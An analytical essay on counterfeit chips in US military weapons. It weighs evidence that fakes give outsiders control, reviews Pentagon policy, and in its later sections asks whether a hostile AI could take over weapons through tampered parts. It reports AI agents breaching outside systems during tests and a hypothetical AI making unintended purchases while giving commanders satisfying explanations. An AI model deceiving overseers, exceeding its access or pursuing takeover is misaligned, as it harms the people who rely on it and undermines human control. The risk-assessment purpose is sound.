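| VisionTech's chips | Relabeled chips of many types | Workshops in China, for profit | He sold to the military market, but perhaps didn't know for which weapons | Customers sent many back. The Navy feared grounded aircraft and attacks on friendly ones | No way found |
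| Vasquez's chips | Old chips with false labels | Chinese suppliers on his instructions, for profit | In part. He believed that eight were for the B-1 bomber | No failure reported | No way found |
| Switches that F-Secure examined | Altered hardware with hidden start-up code | Unknown forgers, to get past Cisco's authenticity check | No sign of it | Some stopped passing data after an upgrade | No way found, but easy to add |
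| Aksoy's network equipment | Older Cisco devices, often with pirated software and extra components | Workers in China, for profit | Unclear | Failures, and damage to users' networks | No way reported |
| F-16 ejection seat | About ten suspect transistors and chips | Unknown | Unknown | The parachute did not open and the pilot died. Nobody has shown that the parts were to blame | Very unlikely, since the sequencer had no power until he ejected |
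| North Korean missiles | 42 of 81 traced parts suspected or confirmed fakes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody reported looking |

As far as anyone could trace them, the parts came through sellers the manufacturer had not authorized. In every case where investigators learned a seller's motive, it was money. Nobody described a signal, date or condition that would have triggered any of the parts.

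The cases differ mainly in how informative the last column is. It is very informative for the ejection seat but almost uninformative for the North Korean missiles, because their investigators were not looking for implants.

A saboteur would also need both to alter a part and to choose who receives it, and the cases show these only separately. The forgers of the Cisco switches added functions to them, but there is no sign that they chose who would get them. Vasquez believed he was supplying a bomber, but he supplied old chips with false labels. Aksoy comes closest to doing both, since his altered devices ended up in classified systems, but he sold through about 25 online storefronts, which gave him little control over who bought them.

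### The premises of the control argument

The argument from "counterfeits get in" to "an outsider has control" skips several steps. Written out, it requires all of the following:

1. The part contains an added function.
2. The part sits where that function matters to the weapon.
3. A trigger can reach it.
4. The outsider has chosen the effect.
5. Enough units act together to matter.
6. The part survives testing and repair until somebody uses it.

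The Defense Science Board (2017), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, considered the same problem from the attacker's side. Its task force thought an attacker has to study the weapon and its suppliers, make the malicious part, get it into the weapon, and trigger it. It thought completing all four steps takes significant effort and possibly years.

Counterfeits have reached places where an added function would matter, including an interceptor's mission computer and a Navy helicopter's targeting sight. *Not All Parts Are Created Equal* (Horvath, 2017), a paper by a Marine aircraft maintenance officer at the Air War College, adds the flight computer of an F-15 fighter, where a counterfeit chip was found in January 2008. A search then found four more falsely marked chips in a supply warehouse. The known cases support this premise best, and it is a serious finding in itself. But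 installing an old memory chip in a mission computer does not give the chip any new function.

There is much less evidence that counterfeit parts contain an added function. Among the cases in the table, only the fake Cisco equipment had one, and its purpose was to make the equipment salable. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) warned that "a handful of rogue transistors" could in principle undermine a device containing several chips, so a quick look at the silicon could miss an implant. But this warning isn't evidence that anyone put such transistors into a part that a recycler had sanded.

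A part can be triggered without a radio receiver if it responds to something else, and the Defense Science Board listed location, time, temperature, vibration and sound among the possibilities. This somewhat weakens the argument that a transistor or a memory chip has no way to receive a command. The part would still need circuitry to sense the condition, and an outsider would still need to bring the condition about. An outsider can send a data packet to a network switch within reach, but can't do much about the temperature inside a helicopter's sight.

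There is one case of deliberate action against equipment containing imitation chips, and it did not involve weapons. FTDI, a chip company, issued an update to a Windows driver that disabled equipment containing clones of its chips. The Defense Science Board took this as a demonstration of the full cycle of insertion, activation and effect. It is a real example of remote action against cloned parts, but the companies that put the clones into the equipment, presumably to save money, were unconnected to FTDI, which wanted the clones removed. The command also came through a software update from Microsoft, which an interceptor in its canister does not receive.

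The episode shows that a clone without an implant can still expose its owner to outside action if it differs from the original in a way an outsider can exploit. This is a reason to worry more about clones in equipment that takes updates or connects to a network than about those in a power supply.

Getting counterfeit parts into enough units is not very difficult, since L-3 put chips from one purchase into hundreds of cockpit displays. It is unclear whether those units could act together, and none of the cases is an example of this.

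Military and industry writers disagree about whether an implant would pass testing. Horvath thought China was unlikely to make new counterfeits containing malicious code, because the extra functions would make such a complex part fail its tests. Sawyer (2014), in *Counterfeit threat taking malicious turn?*, argued that malicious code would lie dormant until triggered and so would probably pass. Sawyer worked for Avnet, an authorized distributor that profits from distrust of other sources, but his argument is stronger, since routine tests only check whether a chip does its job. Horvath's point applies to an incompetent saboteur, or to a workshop imitating a complicated chip it doesn't fully understand.

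The six premises are not independent, because an intelligence service able to add a hidden function would probably also think about the trigger and the tests. Assigning a probability to each premise and multiplying them would therefore be a mistake, and the premises are better used as a checklist. A new find that supports only the premise about location adds another example of something already well established.

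### Command, timed sabotage and random failure

If a cockpit display goes dark over hostile territory, someone may have sent it a command, its maker may have set it in advance to fail on that date or under those conditions, or it may have worn out. The pilot faces the same problem in each case, but the enemy's power over the pilot is very different.

To control a part by command, an enemy needs a route into the equipment that is open when he wants to use it. With that route, he can wait for years, strike during a battle, or hold back if the crisis passes. The alarming view of counterfeits, that they give an outsider control, assumes that such a route exists.

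Sabotage can be triggered by a timer or by a condition that arises in normal use, and neither requires contact with the part after delivery. Volkswagen used the second kind of trigger in software that ran its cars cleanly during emissions tests and let them pollute far more on the road. The Defense Science Board used that case to show how hard such a function can be to detect. A missile could likewise contain a chip that fails above a certain altitude, but the chip's maker couldn't spare a missile that his own side had captured or wanted to buy.

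No one controls when a part fails at random, even if the part is counterfeit. Carl Levin told the Senate hearing that the failure of one part can leave a soldier or pilot exposed "at the worst possible time", according to ABC News' *Senate Homes in on China’s Role in Counterfeit Parts Entering DOD’s* (2011). This can happen without an enemy causing it. Hard flying, heat and vibration put the most stress on a weak chip, so it is more likely to fail when the crew needs it than when the aircraft is parked.

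An enemy could also deliberately supply parts that wear out early. In *Traceability and Risk Analysis Strategies for Addressing Counterfeit Electronics in Supply Chains*, DiMase, Collier and colleagues list premature failure among the possible effects of a "tampered" part, which they think would probably be the work of a hostile state. Such sabotage could do a lot of damage over a long war, but it would change only the failure rate. The saboteur couldn't choose when a part failed, and would know little more than the dishonest dealer about which units had already failed.

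Engineers can rarely tell from one failed display whether the failure was deliberate, since deliberate effects can look like ordinary electrical or mechanical faults. Failures across a fleet are better evidence. Worn parts tend to fail according to their age, production lot and the conditions they have been through. If displays of different ages, in aircraft at different bases, all went dark in the same minute, engineers would have good reason to look for a command that triggered the failures.

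### The odds of failing together

Suppose that 100 aircraft each contain a doubtful chip, and that each chip has a 0.1 chance of failing during a particular mission, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that 50 or more fail is the sum

P(50 or more) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 50 to 100,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* aircraft out of 100. The commander should expect to lose about ten. He has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of losing 20 or more. His chance of losing 50 or more is about 6 in 10²⁴. If the fleet had flown such a mission every second since the Big Bang, this would almost certainly never have happened.

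If all 100 chips instead contain the same implant and respond to the same signal, the chance of losing 50 or more is the chance that the trigger works. If that chance is one half, a loss this large is nearly 10²³ times as likely as before. A control channel would therefore be much more valuable to an enemy than a supply of bad parts, even if the bad parts brought down more aircraft over the years.

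The calculated result also depends heavily on how many units the saboteur reaches. An implant in a single aircraft could kill its crew but couldn't disable the fleet. If the implant is in only 30 of the 100 aircraft, a perfect trigger disables those 30. For at least 50 to be disabled, at least 20 of the other 70 would have to fail by chance, and the probability of that is about 1 in 90,000.

Many aircraft can also fail at once because their chips came from the same bad production lot. This is an example of *correlated failure*, in which many units fail together from a shared cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that all the aircraft received chips from a very bad lot, in which each chip has a 0.6 chance of failing on the mission. Otherwise, each chip has about a 0.074 chance of failing. Averaged over both possibilities, a chip still has a 0.1 chance of failing, but the chance of losing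 50 or more aircraft is now about 1 in 20.

Those numbers are illustrative, and 0.6 is a severe assumption. L-3's worst factory failure rate for the suspect display chips was 27 percent. If every chip in the fleet had a 0.27 chance of failing on one mission, the chance of losing 50 or more aircraft would be about 1 in a million, which is still far higher than for independent failures at 0.1. Ordinary wear would also spread the failures over weeks or months. For a bad lot to bring down many aircraft on one mission, something has to stress all its chips at once. Cold could do this to commercial chips falsely labeled as military, because the whole fleet might fly into it on the same night.

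So a mass failure wouldn't prove that anyone was controlling the parts. It could still help an enemy who hadn't caused it. An enemy who learned that a fleet's radars failed in severe cold, for example, could attack on a cold night. The Defense Science Board called this kind of defect a latent vulnerability and thought that exploiting one might be the cheapest and least risky way to attack a weapon, because the attacker doesn't have to plant anything. Exercises by all three military services had shown that this was feasible. But the attacker has to know about the weakness, and a dealer in Shenzhen who doesn't know which aircraft contain his chips can't tell him about it.

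Discovering a bad part can also keep aircraft out of service. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting F-35 fighters after learning that a magnet in an engine component contained an alloy from China, Military Times reported. The magnet was not a counterfeit chip, and the Pentagon decided that the alloy was harmless. By then, 18 finished aircraft had sat outside the factory for about half the summer. An enemy might be able to keep aircraft on the ground for a while, without any implant, by letting the Pentagon find out about a real fraud.

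### The case for worrying about the route

Officials and officers who fear cloned chips with hidden access have a reasonable argument. Counterfeit traders have already done what looks like the hardest part of sabotage, getting an unauthorized part into a weapon, and they did it with chips they had washed in a river. An intelligence service could make a better chip, forge better papers and charge less, so it should manage at least as well.

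The Defense Science Board wrote that the continued discovery of counterfeits proves that criminals less sophisticated than a hostile state can penetrate the supply chain. Military Times reported that Pentagon officials worried an adversary might use the 2022 chip shortage to sell a cloned part with a back door. In *Cyber Supply Chain Security* (Van Etten, 2016), an Air Force major called back doors one of the most serious concerns about the supply chain and urged the Pentagon to use trusted designers, factories and dealers for most of its electronics.

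The Defense Science Board's report also contains the closest thing to official evidence that someone has tried to plant something malicious in important weapons. Its task force had seen cases that it thought might have been failed attempts. It gave no details, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the parts were counterfeits or why the task force suspected an attack. A few pages later, it called evidence of successful insertion in American weapons scarce. Still, the task force had looked closely at the problem and thought some cases suspicious enough to mention in a public report, which is a reason not to dismiss hidden access as pure fantasy.

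The other warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. Van Etten, citing scientists, wrote that adversaries were already installing back doors in "military grade" microchips. This seems to refer to the disputed access feature in the ProASIC3 chip, which is a genuine part rather than a counterfeit. Military Times recalled a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story about tiny spy chips in servers, which the companies involved denied. Even if the story was true, the chips were added at the factories that built the servers, and brokers had nothing to do with them.

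Sawyer's "malicious counterfeits" have the same problem. He described chips altered during design, which could reach the Pentagon through an authorized distributor such as his own employer. He conceded that most of the discussion was "largely theoretical". He was right, however, that the industry bases its safeguards on the assumption that sellers want money, and therefore checks for reclaimed and relabeled parts.

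The counterfeit market proves that a route into military systems exists, and a prudent official should assume that hostile states have noticed it. But an attacker would also need a suitable implant, so the route's existence bears on only one of the six premises. The finds in the table don't show that anyone has used the route for such an attack, or that it suits one well.

### Whether a saboteur can aim through a broker

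Brokers can easily get parts into weapons, but an attacker would struggle to use them to put a particular part in a particular weapon. The Defense Science Board distinguished access to a supply chain from precision, meaning an effect that the attacker can predict and control. The worldwide commercial market offers plenty of access but little precision, because it is hard to predict which parts will end up in a weapon. The supply chain that a contractor designs for building a new weapon is difficult to enter, but an attacker who gets in knows where his part will go.

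DiMase and colleagues describe how the broker market scatters parts. Equipment makers often buy the same part from several sources, mix the stock, and sell what they don't need at a loss. An independent distributor who buys this surplus is unlikely to get more of the same item, and he usually keeps his sources secret so that nobody can bypass him. A saboteur who released doctored chips into this market would soon lose track of them. Parts can take strange paths, as did the transistors in the SH-60B's sight, which went through a broadcasting company and a scrap dealer. A saboteur who wants to reach a particular target would do better to become the supplier himself, as the people behind the exploding pagers of 2024 did by selling them as a new product.

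This argument against the alarm is sound for common parts, because a doctored copy could end up in many different places. GAO, for example, bought one type of memory chip that the military had used in at least 41 weapon systems and that civilian factories may also have used.

A saboteur can target a weapon more easily through a rare part that no other weapon uses, because a repair depot's order for that part identifies the weapon. The Defense Science Board noted that requests for replacement parts often publicly reveal which parts belong to which systems. It also reported that about 70 percent of a weapon's electronics are obsolete or out of production before the weapon enters service, so such requests are common. The Board considered the supply chain for repairing fielded weapons the most attractive target for a sophisticated adversary because that chain offers both access and precision.

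GAO's undercover purchases suggest how the saboteur would work. He would list the rare part on the trading platforms, answer any inquiry within a day, and offer the lowest price. If he won one order in twenty on average, he would have about a 64 percent chance of winning at least one of the next twenty. One order may supply a whole fleet, as L-3's purchase of the display chips nearly did.

So for rare parts the delivery objection mostly fails, but the saboteur's other problems remain. He needs a working copy of an obsolete chip with something added to it, which is a great deal of work for one small market. Memory and programmable chips are easier, because he may be able to buy genuine old ones and change their contents. But he has to expect the equipment maker to overwrite those contents, as BAE would ordinarily have done with the P-8A's chips. An order for a rare part helps him get chips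 into a particular radar, perhaps in useful numbers, but it doesn't tell him how to send them a signal there.

None of the ten cases looks like this kind of operation. The most suspicious find would be a newly made copy of a part that only one weapon uses, offered at an unusually low price and containing working silicon that doesn't match the original design. An investigator who found one should stop treating it as ordinary fraud.

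### Two Pentagon policies

The Department of Defense has separate policies for counterfeits and for sabotage, and reissued both in February 2024. Instruction 4140.67, *DoD Counterfeit Prevention Policy* (2024), treats counterfeit materiel as a threat to "personnel safety and mission assurance". It requires the department's components to buy parts still in production from authorized sources, test according to risk, and report counterfeits within 60 days to GIDEP, the government's exchange for reports of bad parts. They must also notify criminal investigators and try to recover the money.

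Instruction 5200.44, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), addresses the risk of deliberate attack, in which "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function to, or otherwise subvert" a system. The 2012 version named foreign intelligence, terrorists and other hostile elements as possible attackers. Engineers must identify the components that a weapon's mission depends on, including spare parts, and the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses the threat from their suppliers. Discovered or suspected attacks through the supply chain are reported to the Pentagon's intelligence chief and the National Security Agency. Separate purchasing rules, *239.7300 Scope of subpart*, put parts of the instruction into effect.

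Instruction 5200.44 also partly covers the rare parts that would help a saboteur target a particular system. Chips custom-made for a critical system must come from a Pentagon-accredited supplier unless a senior official approves an exception. But the rule doesn't cover a standard commercial chip that has gone out of production and that only one old radar still uses.

Keeping the policies on counterfeits and implants separate makes sense because they require different work from different people. A purchasing officer can keep out many counterfeits by checking that sellers are authorized. To find an implant, someone has to choose a few chips to open and compare with the design. If the Pentagon merged the two problems, it might send every sanded chip to its counterintelligence analysts and overwhelm them with ordinary fraud cases. It might also encourage contractors to think that a part that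 passes counterfeit tests has no implants, or that buying from an authorized dealer protects against chips altered at the factory.

Some official guidance does group faulty parts with deliberate tampering. The Department of Defense's *DoD Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) listed "malicious code insertions or counterfeit parts" together as examples of threats. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's examples of what contractors should report (DCSA 2021) included a device that does something outside its original design and a device lot with a unique failure. The first could be an implant, while the second is what one would expect from a bad batch. Grouping them makes sense for reporting, because a technician who sees an odd failure cannot tell which one caused it.

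The gap between the policies is the greater problem. Instruction 5200.44 directs officials to guard against "counterfeit components or malicious functions" in accordance with Instruction 4140.67, the counterfeit instruction. But Instruction 4140.67 contains no method for finding malicious functions and mentions tampering only as a subject for staff training. The Defense Science Board had already found a similar gap in 2017. Mandatory counterfeit reporting did not address hardware trojans, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules had just excluded embedded software from the definition of a counterfeit part. No Pentagon system existed mainly to collect reports on attacks through electronic components.

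A suspect chip can go through the whole process for handling counterfeits without anyone asking whether it contains added code or circuitry. An inspector sees sanding marks, the contractor files a report and replaces the part, and fraud investigators pursue the seller. Once the investigations and lawsuits are over, Instruction 4140.67 requires the department to mutilate the counterfeits, so nobody can examine them later. For most parts, this is a sensible way to prevent resale. For a memory or programmable chip from an interceptor's mission computer, it would be worth first reading its contents and comparing its silicon with the original.

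## What the pattern implies for claims about a hostile AI

In nearly all the warnings about counterfeit parts, the feared controller is a government, usually China's. Some people now also fear an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users don't share. They may see the fake chips already inside missiles and aircraft as a ready-made way for it to gain access.

Writers on AI risk discuss tampered hardware and AI systems gaining power over weapons, but nobody appears to have published an argument that AI could gain that power through counterfeit parts.

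### The nearest published claims

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) warned that if the United States tried to build an AI far more capable than people, Chinese-made components could introduce "physical CCP trojan horses" into the data centers (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Their main example is the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server that monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of these chips. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the parts.

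They interviewed more than 100 specialists but blacked out many technical details, so outsiders can't check some of the most alarming claims. They worry about a state controlling parts that are genuine products of their named makers. They treat the danger that people might lose control of the AI itself as a separate problem.

Other warnings about hardware also concern states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* argues that control over physical components, even in military hardware, could let someone "paralyze U.S. society or government" in a crisis. The National Defense University's *Major Concerns About Microelectronics* cites undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made solar power inverters. Osborne's *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026) does discuss counterfeit chips alongside AI, but as a threat to the security of AI systems. The published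 concern is therefore mostly that an outsider could use hardware to attack an AI, rather than that a hostile AI could use hardware to attack others.

The closest claim about AI is a hypothetical case in *Signals in the Noise* (2026). A defense ministry gives an AI access to its inventory, procurement and transport systems. The AI starts making purchases its commanders did not intend, and gives explanations that satisfy them. Over six months the ministry comes to depend on the wrong suppliers, and when a real disruption comes, forward positions run short. This AI does harm through a military supply chain, but people gave it the job, and it doesn't tamper with any part.

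Most other accounts also begin with access that people grant. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the pressure of war could lead armed forces to give a misaligned AI more information, power and autonomy, though it adds that both steps need empirical work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI inside a nuclear command system that gives harmless-sounding reasons while steering toward a launch. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns of an autonomous hacking program that a military builds and then can't control. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* restates an argument by the research group Forethought that a person attempting a coup could use advanced hacking abilities to disable or seize many autonomous weapons at once.

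*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically don't spell out the physical steps. Counterfeit chips might seem to supply those steps, because they are physical and some are already inside weapons. Whether they do depends on whether the AI is supposed to take over fakes already in service or arrange new ones.

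### Taking over counterfeits already in service

Even if a hostile AI knew which cockpit displays contain the memory chips from Hong Dark, it could not use a hidden command in the chips unless one existed, however capable it was. Nobody reported one. As far as investigators could tell, somebody had resurfaced and relabeled the chips to sell them.

A recycled chip differs from a genuine chip of the same type only in being more likely to break. Any design flaw in the recycled chip is also in the genuine one, so an AI that found a flaw in an old Xilinx chip could use it just as well against an aircraft whose parts came from an authorized dealer.

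An AI with access to repair records might work out which aircraft had the weakest chips and time an attack for a very cold night, when those chips would be more likely to fail. But to read the Air Force's repair records, it would already have to be inside an Air Force network, either by breaking in or because somebody let it in. It could probably do more damage there than by waiting for old memory chips to fail.

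Most reported counterfeits are recycled or remarked chips. The idea of inherited control is wrong for a chip whose circuit and contents nobody has changed. Inspectors could still be wrong about a particular chip, since the usual tests would miss a well-made implant.

If a state had hidden such an implant in what looked like an ordinary fake, an AI could in principle take over the state's control channel, but it would need to know the trigger. If the device accepted a million guesses a second, an AI could try every 32-bit number in about 72 minutes, but trying every 64-bit number would take more than 580,000 years. A chip inside a stored missile can't accept guesses while it has no power. The AI would do better to hack the government agency that designed the trigger and steal it.

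Counterfeit network equipment is a partial exception. OODA Loop's *Closing the Backdoor* (2008) judged that it would probably not be a suitable place for a back door or a reliable kill switch. That judgment looks too confident after F-Secure's 2020 examination of two counterfeit switches, which found that the forgers had put hidden code into machines that businesses were using every day.

The code in the counterfeit switches did not accept outside commands, so an AI couldn't use it to control them. An AI could still exploit the weaknesses that came with the forgery: a disabled software check and old flaws that the owner may be unable to fix with an update. An AI that is good at finding software flaws would gain the most from machines like these.

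A hostile AI would still have to reach a counterfeit switch over a network, and intruders have taken control of genuine Cisco products too. What it could do next would depend on what passed through the switch. If the network carried orders to weapons, the consequences could be very serious. Nobody has said publicly what Onur Aksoy's fakes did in the classified systems where they turned up.

### Arranging new tampered parts

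An AI could instead try to have new parts made with something hidden in them and get them into weapons. It would face the same problems as a hostile state: the time required, the need for other people's cooperation, and limited reach.

The Defense Science Board thought that such an operation might take a human attacker years. The broker trade is slow too. The transistors in the Navy helicopter's sight reached a company in Massachusetts more than two years before they went into a filter. AI companies replace their models much faster than that, so an AI's plan would have to continue after the model that made it was replaced.

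*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how misaligned AI agents, if a company hands its AI research over to them, could influence the training of their successors to make them similarly misaligned. An AI in that position could perhaps pursue a plan for years. But it would already be running a leading AI company's research, and a doctored chip in a spare-parts warehouse would be a slow and uncertain way to add to that influence.

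The record is less reassuring about whether people would cooperate with a hostile AI. GAO's fictitious company got onto trading platforms that never contacted its references, and workshops in China printed the markings Vasquez specified on chips. An AI with money and an email account might manage much the same, and the people helping it wouldn't need to know it was an AI.

Those people supplied relabeled chips, however, and relabeling a chip doesn't put an implant in it. Changing the silicon takes a design and a factory willing to make it. Brookings (2016) noted that hardware attacks are harder to carry out than software attacks because "far fewer people have the necessary skills and access." Each extra firm involved also keeps invoices, and the Senate's staff used invoices to find the brokers, though not the workshops. An AI's plan could fail if somebody investigated one odd part that closely.

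An AI might be better able than any seller in the record to get a counterfeit part into a chosen weapon. Brokers scatter parts, so a saboteur who relies on brokers usually can't choose the weapon. An AI that ran a ministry's purchasing, as in *Signals in the Noise*, would know which depot needed which obsolete chip and could pick the seller.

Armed forces are already using AI to study their suppliers. In *AI exposes hidden risks in US military supply chain tied to China* (Bennett, 2026), Brandon Daniels, the head of the supply-chain software company Exiger, says that AI is exposing weak points in the American military's supply chain. His company gains if people believe this, but the use is plausible, and it should help find bad sellers. If buyers trusted such a tool and stopped checking for themselves, it could let a tampered part through by failing to flag the supplier, even if it couldn't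 place orders. Having someone who doesn't use the tool occasionally check suppliers it has approved would limit this risk.

In the hypothetical case, the AI kept supplies from the front line without altering any components. An AI that controls purchasing would have little need for doctored chips. The counterfeit record therefore makes it less likely that an AI would use them, although it can't show that they wouldn't work.

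### What AI may change in chip design and inspection

The argument that few people have the necessary skills will weaken as AI improves. According to NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws*, a team led by Ramesh Karri found that systems like ChatGPT can create "undetectable" hardware trojans. A test can show only that particular detectors missed them, so "undetectable" is a strong word. Jason Blocklove, the study's lead author, makes the more modest claim that AI tools make it simpler to add such flaws. That is easy to believe, since AI has made much other technical work simpler.

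AI is also helping the defenders. *TrojanLoC* (2025) used language models to find trojans in chip design code and identify the affected lines, using a collection of more than 17,000 designs. But Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, found that representative learning-based detectors failed on test trojans in circuits of industrial size. They built their tests to be hard, so the failure doesn't mean the detectors would miss every real trojan. They also point out that public test circuits are much smaller than modern chips, which is a reason to doubt that a good score on them would carry over to a real product.

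Detectors that examine a chip's design do little to help a repair depot that has bought an obsolete chip from a broker, because the depot has only the chip. Better detectors will mostly help companies that design chips or buy designs from others.

An AI with the skill to tamper with a chip would still need access to its design. A company would give it that access by letting it write parts of the design. If the AI hid something there and reviewers missed it, authorized dealers would sell the chip as a genuine part. We can learn almost nothing about how likely this is from two decades of finding sanded and relabeled chips.

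### Why an AI would more likely use software

In 2026, AI agents broke into real outside systems over networks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and other companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigates a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined that attack during a test of hacking skills. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

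Human attackers have gone much further with the same method. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* reports that in 2025 somebody compromised a handful of widely used packages in a public registry, and routine updates spread the attack to as many as 25,000 projects. Hong Dark needed two years and nearly 30 shipments to supply one distributor with some 28,000 chips, and could do nothing with them after delivery. Whoever controls a software package can often change it the next day, and may see which machines have installed it.

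Software can also damage equipment directly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly caused Iran to lose 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant.

Attackers may be able to tamper with hardware without planting anything in it. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reported that the security firm Eclypsium changed an AI model's answers by remotely altering the memory of the Nvidia equipment it ran on. In one demonstration, the model became far more likely to predict a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach one of two management processors, and the owner must have switched off certain protections. Nvidia said that strong memory protections block the attack, so the weakness is in how people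 set up genuine equipment.

An AI that can already get into networks has little reason to start with chip brokers. This is a good argument that network intrusion is the likelier route, but it leaves several questions unresolved.

Some weapons, such as an interceptor in its canister, are not on a network, so a tampered part remains one of the few ways to compromise them, along with maintenance computers and software loaded at the depot. Tampered hardware can also be harder to fix. Owners can often repair a software flaw with an update, but Brookings noted that replacing corrupted hardware can be extremely difficult and expensive. An AI that wanted a hold on a system for ten years might therefore accept the slower method of tampering with parts.

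The incidents of 2026 are evidence about AI ability and poor containment, but they are much weaker evidence about what an AI with long-term plans would choose. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, which has nothing to do with weapons.

AI-run weapons are a larger gap, and counterfeits have no bearing on them. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called autonomous weapons a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare* (2026). He also worried about the Pentagon's dependence on privately developed software not designed for military use. If an AI flies the aircraft or picks the target, it has control by design, and removing every counterfeit chip from the aircraft would not change that.

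### Damage without anyone in control

Unreliable parts would make a war against a hostile AI harder, as they would any other war. Brookings' *Compromised By Design* warns that the early failure of counterfeit parts could be disastrous. The AI strategy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also seems to treat supply chains as a matter of fighting ability, since it lists securing them under military strength and its measures against loss of control are about making AI systems follow instructions.

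Breaking equipment is much easier than controlling it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one attack from the report by Harris and Harris that could cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. China could prolong the outage by delaying replacement parts. The details of the attack are secret, so outsiders can't test the estimate.

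Fear of implants could also do harm even where no implant exists. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s in 2022 over a magnet that turned out to be harmless. A hostile AI, or a hostile government, might get a similar result by spreading a convincing false report that a common chip contained a back door. According to Scripps News, a false American intelligence report written with AI's help, which claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, almost led the military to board the ship.

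A false warning of this kind would be hard to disprove, especially for an obsolete part, because engineers may have no known-good design to compare the part with. Keeping reference samples and design records for the most important chips would let engineers check such a warning much sooner. Without them, commanders would have to choose between grounding the aircraft and flying them without knowing whether the warning was true.
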